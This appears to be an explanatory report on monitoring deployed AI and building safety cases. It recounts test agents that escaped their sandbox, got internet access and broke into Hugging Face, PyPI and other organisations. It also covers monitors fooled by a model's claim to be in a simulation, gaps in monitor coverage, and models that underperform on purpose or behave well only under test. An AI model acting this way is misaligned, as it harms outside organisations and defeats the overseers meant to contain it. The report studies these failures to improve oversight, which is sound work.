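| OpenAI agent accesses an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | At least 6 weeks |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 9 days from the start |

In July, OpenAI was testing how well an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they gained it on 8 July and three days later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI linked this to the breach the next day, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

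OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scan to the security tests and advised that there was no need to stop them. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of a server the agents used. They took the server offline, but the tests resumed on 7 July, the day before the agents got out.

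Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. At least two of its monitors worked, so better recall alone would not have prevented the breach. The new rule might have, because it requires staff to pause an activity unless they can show that the alarm is false. If staff had applied it on 27 June, they could have stopped the tests 11 days before the agents escaped.

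OpenAI was also not monitoring the agents' reasoning in these tests. It had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding work, and is now extending it and aims to cover every task in which a model can use tools. It says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this judgement after learning exactly what the agents had done.

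OpenAI is also adding sensors to individual machines, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and software to shut down a whole class of tests at once. These measures take computing power away from other work. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems.

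Hugging Face had no access to the agents' reasoning or activations. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that the company credited the detection of unusual behaviour in its own infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### Anthropic's search of its records

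OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them a Claude model had broken into real organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Nobody was watching the runs in real time, and Anthropic generally checked only a sample of its test records afterwards. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the breaches.

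In one of these runs, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for Python software. PyPI's security system removed the package after about an hour, far quicker than Anthropic's review, but 15 real systems had already run the code.

False alarms are a much smaller problem in tests like these than on a public service, because there is less traffic. A monitor with 99% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would have raised about 147 alarms over the 141,006 runs, including all or nearly all of the six real cases. Even at two hours per alarm, one person could have checked them all in under two months. Testers had turned off safeguards in a setting where close monitoring was practical and most likely to find a real problem.

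Anthropic's first search missed some runs that also had internet access. It found them in August, along with a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found nothing else as serious as the same four incidents, which comprised seven runs, or fewer than one for every million records Claude reviewed.

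Anthropic later tested whether its current monitors would have caught the first three incidents. It reports that the new real-time monitors catch such behaviour reliably, and that the classifiers on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents. The classifiers that check autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. Monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they accepted the model's mistaken claim that it was in a simulation.

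Three cases are too few to estimate recall, since a monitor that catches all three could still have a recall as low as 37% at 95% confidence. The miss by the chain-of-thought monitors is more informative because it reveals a cause of failure that could recur. A monitor that relies on the model's account of its situation can repeat the model's mistakes. A check on network traffic avoids this weakness because the traffic shows whether the model has reached the internet, even when the model's account is wrong.

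### Traffic that nobody checks

A monitor that checks a random share c of sessions, with recall r on those, catches only c × r of all harmful sessions, because it misses every harmful session it doesn't check.

Anthropic monitors all of some internal traffic but as little as 0.02% of other traffic, with about 50 sessions a week going to human reviewers, according to a summary of its August 2026 Risk Report (ai.rud.is, 2026). At 0.02% coverage, even a perfect monitor would catch only one harmful session in 5,000. The summary adds that Anthropic's after-the-event monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters.

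Companies can also overestimate their coverage. A classifier that is switched off raises no alarms, so from the outside it can look the same as one that finds nothing wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help.

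The developer can detect this kind of failure with little effort by regularly sending harmless test messages that the classifier should flag, and investigating if no alarm arrives. This test shows whether the monitor is running and its alarms reach someone, but it doesn't measure what share of new attacks the classifier catches.

### What developers cannot see

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer then receives none of the four signals and can't stop a session or close an account. It can distribute a classifier with the model, but users can run the model without it. A company that hosts the model for others could monitor its customers, but nobody can monitor someone who runs the model at home.

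Better monitoring of closed models can achieve only a limited amount because it doesn't cover downloaded models. Suppose half of all harmful sessions use downloaded models. A monitor with 99% recall on a closed service would then catch less than half of the total. If the monitor drove more misusers to downloaded models, the closed service would look safer while total harm stayed the same.

Defences at the point of harm still work, but they protect only the organisations that install them. Hugging Face's detection system did not have to identify the model attacking it, and the gate that checks commands against the grid company's model of its network will reject a dangerous command from any source.

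Developers also have a limited view of some closed models. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 has the full safeguards, but some partners use Mythos 5 without the cyberattack classifiers so that they can do defensive security work. We can therefore learn little about how these partners use Mythos 5 from evidence about the monitors on Fable 5. Anthropic now asks outside testers to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and to end any run that leaves its permitted scope.

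Even with every safeguard on, the developer sees only what passes through its servers. If an agent postpones a pump inspection and the pump later fails, the developer may have a record of the agent's message, but it won't learn of the failure unless somebody reports it.

Harm can also be spread too thinly to show up in any one session. Suppose many water companies follow a model's slightly bad maintenance advice, which raises the yearly failure rate of their 10,000 pumps from 2% to 2.2%, or from 200 expected failures to 220. The companies would have to pool their figures to notice, and even then one bad year would prove little, because the yearly number varies by about 14 through chance alone. After four years there would be about 80 extra failures against a chance variation of 28, which is hard to dismiss, but by then the companies may have changed models several times.

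### NIST's report and outside access

The US government has begun to study these gaps. On 9 March 2026, NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report draws on a literature review and three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held with practitioners in 2025.

Spoiled Lunch's *NIST Maps the Hard Parts of Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* (2026) lists the NIST report's six categories of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The four signals that developers watch are most useful for security. They show much less about human factors, such as whether operators have stopped checking a model's advice, and may show nothing about impacts that appear only in national statistics.

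A summary of the report by the consultancy iason mentions several practical obstacles to monitoring. Different systems keep separate logs, reliable data on what happened is hard to collect, and monitoring costs money and can intrude on privacy. For large-scale impacts, even deciding what to measure is difficult. The report organises these problems but does not claim to solve them, and Rao and colleagues quote practitioners' repeated requests for guidance on methods.

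Outsiders usually depend on the developer to tell them what its monitors have found. After the 2026 breaches, OpenAI and Anthropic gave outsiders more access. OpenAI brought in METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to assess how its agents had behaved. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR access to its records, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it.

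This access has already proved useful. While gathering records for METR, Anthropic discovered the runs that its first search had missed. It also revised its explanation of the breaches. In July, it had described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that two of the models had been biased towards that belief, and that it should not have relied so heavily on their statements.

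These arrangements are voluntary and review incidents that the companies had already disclosed. An inspector who routinely checked a developer's monitoring would need to know how many sessions there were, which ones the monitors covered, what they flagged and what the staff did about it. The inspector would also need to know whether the records were complete, which proofs of inference such as FlashProve's cannot show.

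## Combining proofs, monitors and operating records in one argument

The water company now has a proof about the tank's switching threshold, monitors that check the proof's assumptions, and years of operating records. A regulator can't determine from any one of these alone whether the tank is safe, so engineers combine such evidence in a safety case.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace safety cases to safety-critical industries and join a recent debate about using them for frontier AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and presents safety cases as one way to do this.

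### A safety case for the tank

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes an assurance case as a hierarchy of claims, each derived from narrower claims or directly from evidence such as measurements.

Take the tank whose valve needs 30 seconds to close. The top claim is that the level never passes 10 metres. The monitor hands control to the fallback, which shuts the valve, whenever the reading goes above 9.33 metres. The case then looks like this:

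| Claim | Evidence before use | Check during use |
|---|---|---|
| If the four claims below hold, the level never passes 10 metres | Machine-checked proof of the switching rule | None, unless the design changes |
| The inflow raises the level by at most 0.02 metres a second | Pump specification, past flow records | Flow meter |
| Every reading is within 5 centimetres of the true level | Tests of the sensor at many levels | Comparison with a second sensor |
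| The valve closes within 30 seconds of the command | 300 test closings | Timing of every closing |
| The controller runs the code that the proof describes | Proof about the compiled program | Hash of the program at each start |

The proof replaces one hard question about the whole tank with four easier ones. The monitors alert the operators when one of the four answers changes, and the records help the operators estimate how often that will happen.

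If the valve passed all 300 test closings, the engineers can be 95% confident that it fails at most 1% of the time. If the fallback has to shut the valve 12 times a year, that means at most 0.12 failures a year, or about one every eight years. Some of these failures might not cause a flood, because an operator could reach the hand valve in time. A better proof of the switching rule would not lower the valve's failure rate, so the company should spend its money on the valve.

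### What failure-free operation can establish

The 1% bound assumes that the valve fails on each closing with probability p, independently of other closings. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, since a larger p would make a clean record less likely. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n. The formula also works for hours of operation if the failure rate is constant.

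Aviation regulators expect no catastrophic failure over the life of an aircraft type, which Bloomfield and Rushby translate into a rate of about one failure per billion hours. To show this rate with 95% confidence, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one unit, or 342 years for a thousand units running at once.

In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method avoids the need for impractically long tests. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, for a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and the cost of such systems rarely allows more than 10 copies.

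Extrapolating from the bugs testers have already removed does not help much either. In one program Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over the first six versions. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Their argument makes an exception for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. For a program that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test, the testing time falls from 1.1 million years to 16 days. The tank's valve code might come close to this, because it can run against a simulator. The valve itself takes 30 seconds to close, so the same 14 million tests would take about 13 years and wear out many valves.

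Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise found that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims of reliability. NASA concluded that they have no choice but to use formal methods for life-critical systems. Butler and Finelli were more cautious, pointing out that no experiment can show whether formal verification works better than redundant programs at such low failure rates. The choice between them therefore has to rest on extrapolation or reasoning.

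### Counting a proof as evidence

The 3/n bound uses only the system's operating record. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend Conservative Bayesian Inference, which also uses what engineers learned from proofs and reviews. The engineers state how confident they are that the system has no faults. They then assume that, if it does have faults, its failure rate is the one that gives the most pessimistic prediction.

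Suppose the tank's engineers are 95% confident that it has no faults, and it then runs for a year without failing. If a faulty tank failed often, the year would probably have exposed it. If it failed very rarely, it would probably survive the next ten years too. The worst rate lies somewhere between. Let x be the chance that a faulty tank survives one year. If its failure rate is constant, the chance that the tank survives ten more years is

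(0.95 + 0.05x^11) / (0.95 + 0.05x).

This is smallest, at about 96.4%, when x is about 0.78. The risk over the next ten years is therefore at most 3.6%, whereas the 3/n bound from the same year of records would allow up to three failures a year. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb is that n hours without failure, combined with strong prior confidence, support a prediction of about 10n more failure-free hours.

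Most of this result comes from the engineers' prior confidence. If they are 95% sure that the tank has no faults, they must already give it at least a 95% chance of never failing from a fault. If they were only 80% sure, the ten-year limit would be about 15%. Their prior confidence is a judgement, and a machine-checked proof justifies a high figure only if they also have good evidence for the proof's assumptions.

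Bloomfield and Rushby use the tenfold rule to gather the evidence in stages. A new system may need to run for a total of 100,000 hours without failure across all its copies in the first year. Given the prior evidence, 10,000 hours of testing support a prediction that it will, and ten copies can complete those hours in six weeks. The first year's record then supports a prediction for the larger number of copies in the second year, and so on. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that early users face a higher risk than later ones.

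### When past trials mislead

These calculations assume that future use will resemble the trials. Adding up hours from many copies also assumes that the copies fail independently. Rare, correlated and deliberate failures undermine these assumptions in different ways.

Engineers may learn little about rare faults from even a long operating record if a system has many of them. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman. One system has 100 serious faults, each of which appears once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000, each of which appears once in 100 billion uses. Both fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, engineers will have seen virtually every fault in the first system and can repair them all. They will have seen only about 1% of the faults in the second, so repairing those would barely change its failure rate.

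Correlated failures make backups less useful than they appear. If the water company installed a second valve of a different make, silt from the main could still jam both.

Testing two systems together may not reveal such a link. Butler and Finelli imagine three separately written programs that vote on each output and fail once in 100,000 hours each. If they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. But if two fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who assumed independence would then believe the system was over 300 times more reliable than it is. In an experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would have if the versions had failed independently.

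Copies of one AI model have even more in common, because they share every weight. If a thousand copies receive the same misleading data, they will probably make the same mistake, so a thousand hours of operation spread across them may be much weaker evidence than a thousand independent hours.

Deliberate failures are the hardest to estimate from trials. Suppose one prompt in a billion makes the company's language model give false reports. Random tests will almost never find it, but an attacker who knows the prompt can use it every day. The model may also behave differently when tested. In its 2024 sketches of safety cases for a future model, Anthropic assumed that developers could not rule out the model's ability to underperform on purpose in capability tests. If a model recognises tests and behaves well only during them, the 3/n bound applies only to its behaviour in tests. The proof of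 the tank's switching rule still holds, because it allows for any command.

### Relying on simpler guards

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should place as little trust as possible in AI components. Aircraft engineers combine tests with a thorough understanding of how their software works, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for neural networks. They call guaranteed safe AI speculative. They instead propose surrounding the AI with simpler guards that engineers can verify by conventional methods, as Simplex does.

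This works well for a drone that must stay inside a block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can check its position, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. A self-driving car is harder, because its guard may also need AI to recognise other road users. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian more than five seconds after first detecting her. Its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never correctly predicted her path.

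A car's guard could use simple radar and brake hard for any obstacle, but frequent emergency stops would be unacceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several layers, as in a nuclear power station. One system runs the plant efficiently, a second keeps it within a safe range, and a third shuts it down if the others fail. The second system makes shutdowns rare, and only the third needs very strong evidence.

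The tank could have a similar middle layer. A second AI model, with a different design and training data, could block commands likely to bring the water near the threshold. If this cut the fallback's interventions from 12 a year to 3, and the valve were no more likely to fail in the remaining cases, the limit on failures would fall from 0.12 a year to 0.03. The company would not have to assume that the two models fail independently, because it could count the interventions.

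Bloomfield and Rushby expect much weaker assurance for general-purpose models. Nobody can list a model's hazards without knowing how people will use it, and guardrails built into a model rely on the same perception as the model. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to provide connections for customers to attach outside checks. These checks would help the water company block dangerous valve commands, but not misleading e-mails.

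They also criticise people who warn of existential risk but rely on tests and red teams, which attack a system to find its flaws. They tentatively suggest limiting the failure rate for such risks to one in a trillion, a thousand times stricter than for airliners.

### Keeping the case up to date

A safety case applies only to the system its authors examined. For the water company, some changes invalidate a proof and others invalidate only test results or records:

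| Change | Proofs to redo | Other evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | None, because the proof allows any command | How often the fallback takes over |
| New prompt for the language model | None | Tests of its reports |
| New tool for the language model | Proof of what it can reach | List of hazards |
| Edited valve code | Proof that the code follows the switching rule | Trial on separate equipment |
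| Larger supply pump | Switching rule, with a new threshold | Flow measurements |
| New level sensor | None, if its error stays within 5 centimetres | Sensor tests |

Engineers can automate some of this work. Amazon Web Services did so for s2n, its open-source software for encrypted connections. *Continuous Formal Verification of Amazon s2n* (Chudnov and colleagues, 2018) describes how the company's systems recheck the proofs whenever the code changes. A tool turns the C code into logical formulas, and a solver tries to prove that the code still computes what the specification requires. Since the solver finds most of the steps, programmers seldom have to edit the proof. If the solver fails, either the change has introduced a bug or somebody has to adapt the proof.

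Proofs that people wrote step by step can take far more work to maintain. The seL4 team reported in 2009 that one new feature changed less than 5% of the kernel's code, but repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. The feature affected facts that the rest of the proof relied on.

Proof-repair tools reduce this work for some kinds of change. *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (Ringer and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that rewrites Rocq proofs when programmers replace one representation of data with an equivalent one. AI agents that write proofs could also attempt less regular repairs, as long as they cannot change the theorem being proved.

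Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that engineers should design life-critical systems from the start so that proofs and reliability analysis stay manageable. They recommend keeping the number of interacting parts small. This also limits what engineers have to prove again after a change, as the tank's separate valve code does.

Other changes are unplanned. Valves wear out, sensors get dirty and users start asking new kinds of question. To detect this drift, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend checking minor claims whose failure gives early warning of something worse. For a self-driving car that must never hit a pedestrian, a minor claim could be that it always stays at least a metre away. If one car often breaks this rule, its sensors may be dirty. If the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case probably has a flaw. For the tank, the company could track the valve's closing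 time. If that time has risen from 24 seconds to 28, the proof's assumption still holds, but the valve needs attention before the time reaches 30.

Drift in rare errors takes much longer to detect. Suppose the language model's rate of false pump reports doubles from 0.5% to 1%, and engineers check 200 reports a month. They should expect two false reports a month instead of one, but two could easily occur by chance even if the rate had not changed. After ten months they should expect 20 instead of 10, and an unchanged rate would produce a count that high only about once in 300 cases. By then the provider may have replaced the model. Repeating the evaluator's 2,000 questions after every update would be faster, but it would not reveal that operators had begun to ask about different things.

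Developers also need rules for when to review the whole case. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed to consider updating the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration raises the risk. The second rule matters more because a model can change many times in six months.

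### Safety cases before training

Several of the 2026 incidents happened before the models were publicly released, so a safety case written just before release would come too late to prevent them. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI had already put its largest planned run on hold in August to gather more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

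The documentation should cover three layers of protection:

- Alignment training. Developers look for flawed training tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model recognises that it is in a test.
- Containment. Developers let partly trained models attack the sandbox in order to find its weaknesses, and keep records of agents' activity in storage that nobody can alter.
- Monitoring. Monitors need high recall for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

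The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves to each new stage. It also said frontier training should run without live internet access.

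OpenAI's guidelines rely more heavily on tests and monitors than the tank's case does. Containment comes closest to Bloomfield and Rushby's simple guard, because engineers can specify which connections a sandbox must block and could try to prove that it blocks them. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

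On 1 December, OpenAI proposed extending the idea to the whole industry. Under shared standards, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate each time its models were about to pass a set level of capability. For the first level, the criteria would focus on how well people can monitor the models, since OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as capabilities increase. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. It would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

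### Persuasion and independent challenge

The company that writes a safety case usually wants approval, so it has a reason to look only for favourable evidence. Nancy Leveson, who took part in the experiment with 27 programs, has argued that safety cases therefore encourage confirmation bias, and that engineers should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

The best-known example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod, but it did not deal properly with the fire hazard that probably caused the crash. Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. He also judged that the independent adviser had failed to check their work properly.

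OpenAI's guidelines are meant to build disagreement into the process. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a second team member must look for flaws in the case, estimate the risk separately and write a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then examine the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims, and a new finding that undermines the case, such as a security flaw, triggers a pause of all affected runs.

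In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer thezvi was unsure that this would be enough, but thought it would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it. Its weakness is that the dissenter and the reviewers with a veto all work for OpenAI, and a delay may cost the company a lot of money. An outside reviewer would be more independent, but as the Nimrod's adviser showed, independence helps little unless the reviewer examines the evidence and can insist on changes.

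In the tank's safety case, an outside reviewer might start with the flow meter. Suppose ten years of records contain no reading above the assumed maximum of 0.02 metres a second. The reviewer finds in the meter's manual that its scale ends at that figure, so it would have shown 0.02 even during a surge twice as large. The company would then have to replace the meter and could no longer use the records as evidence that no surge had occurred.
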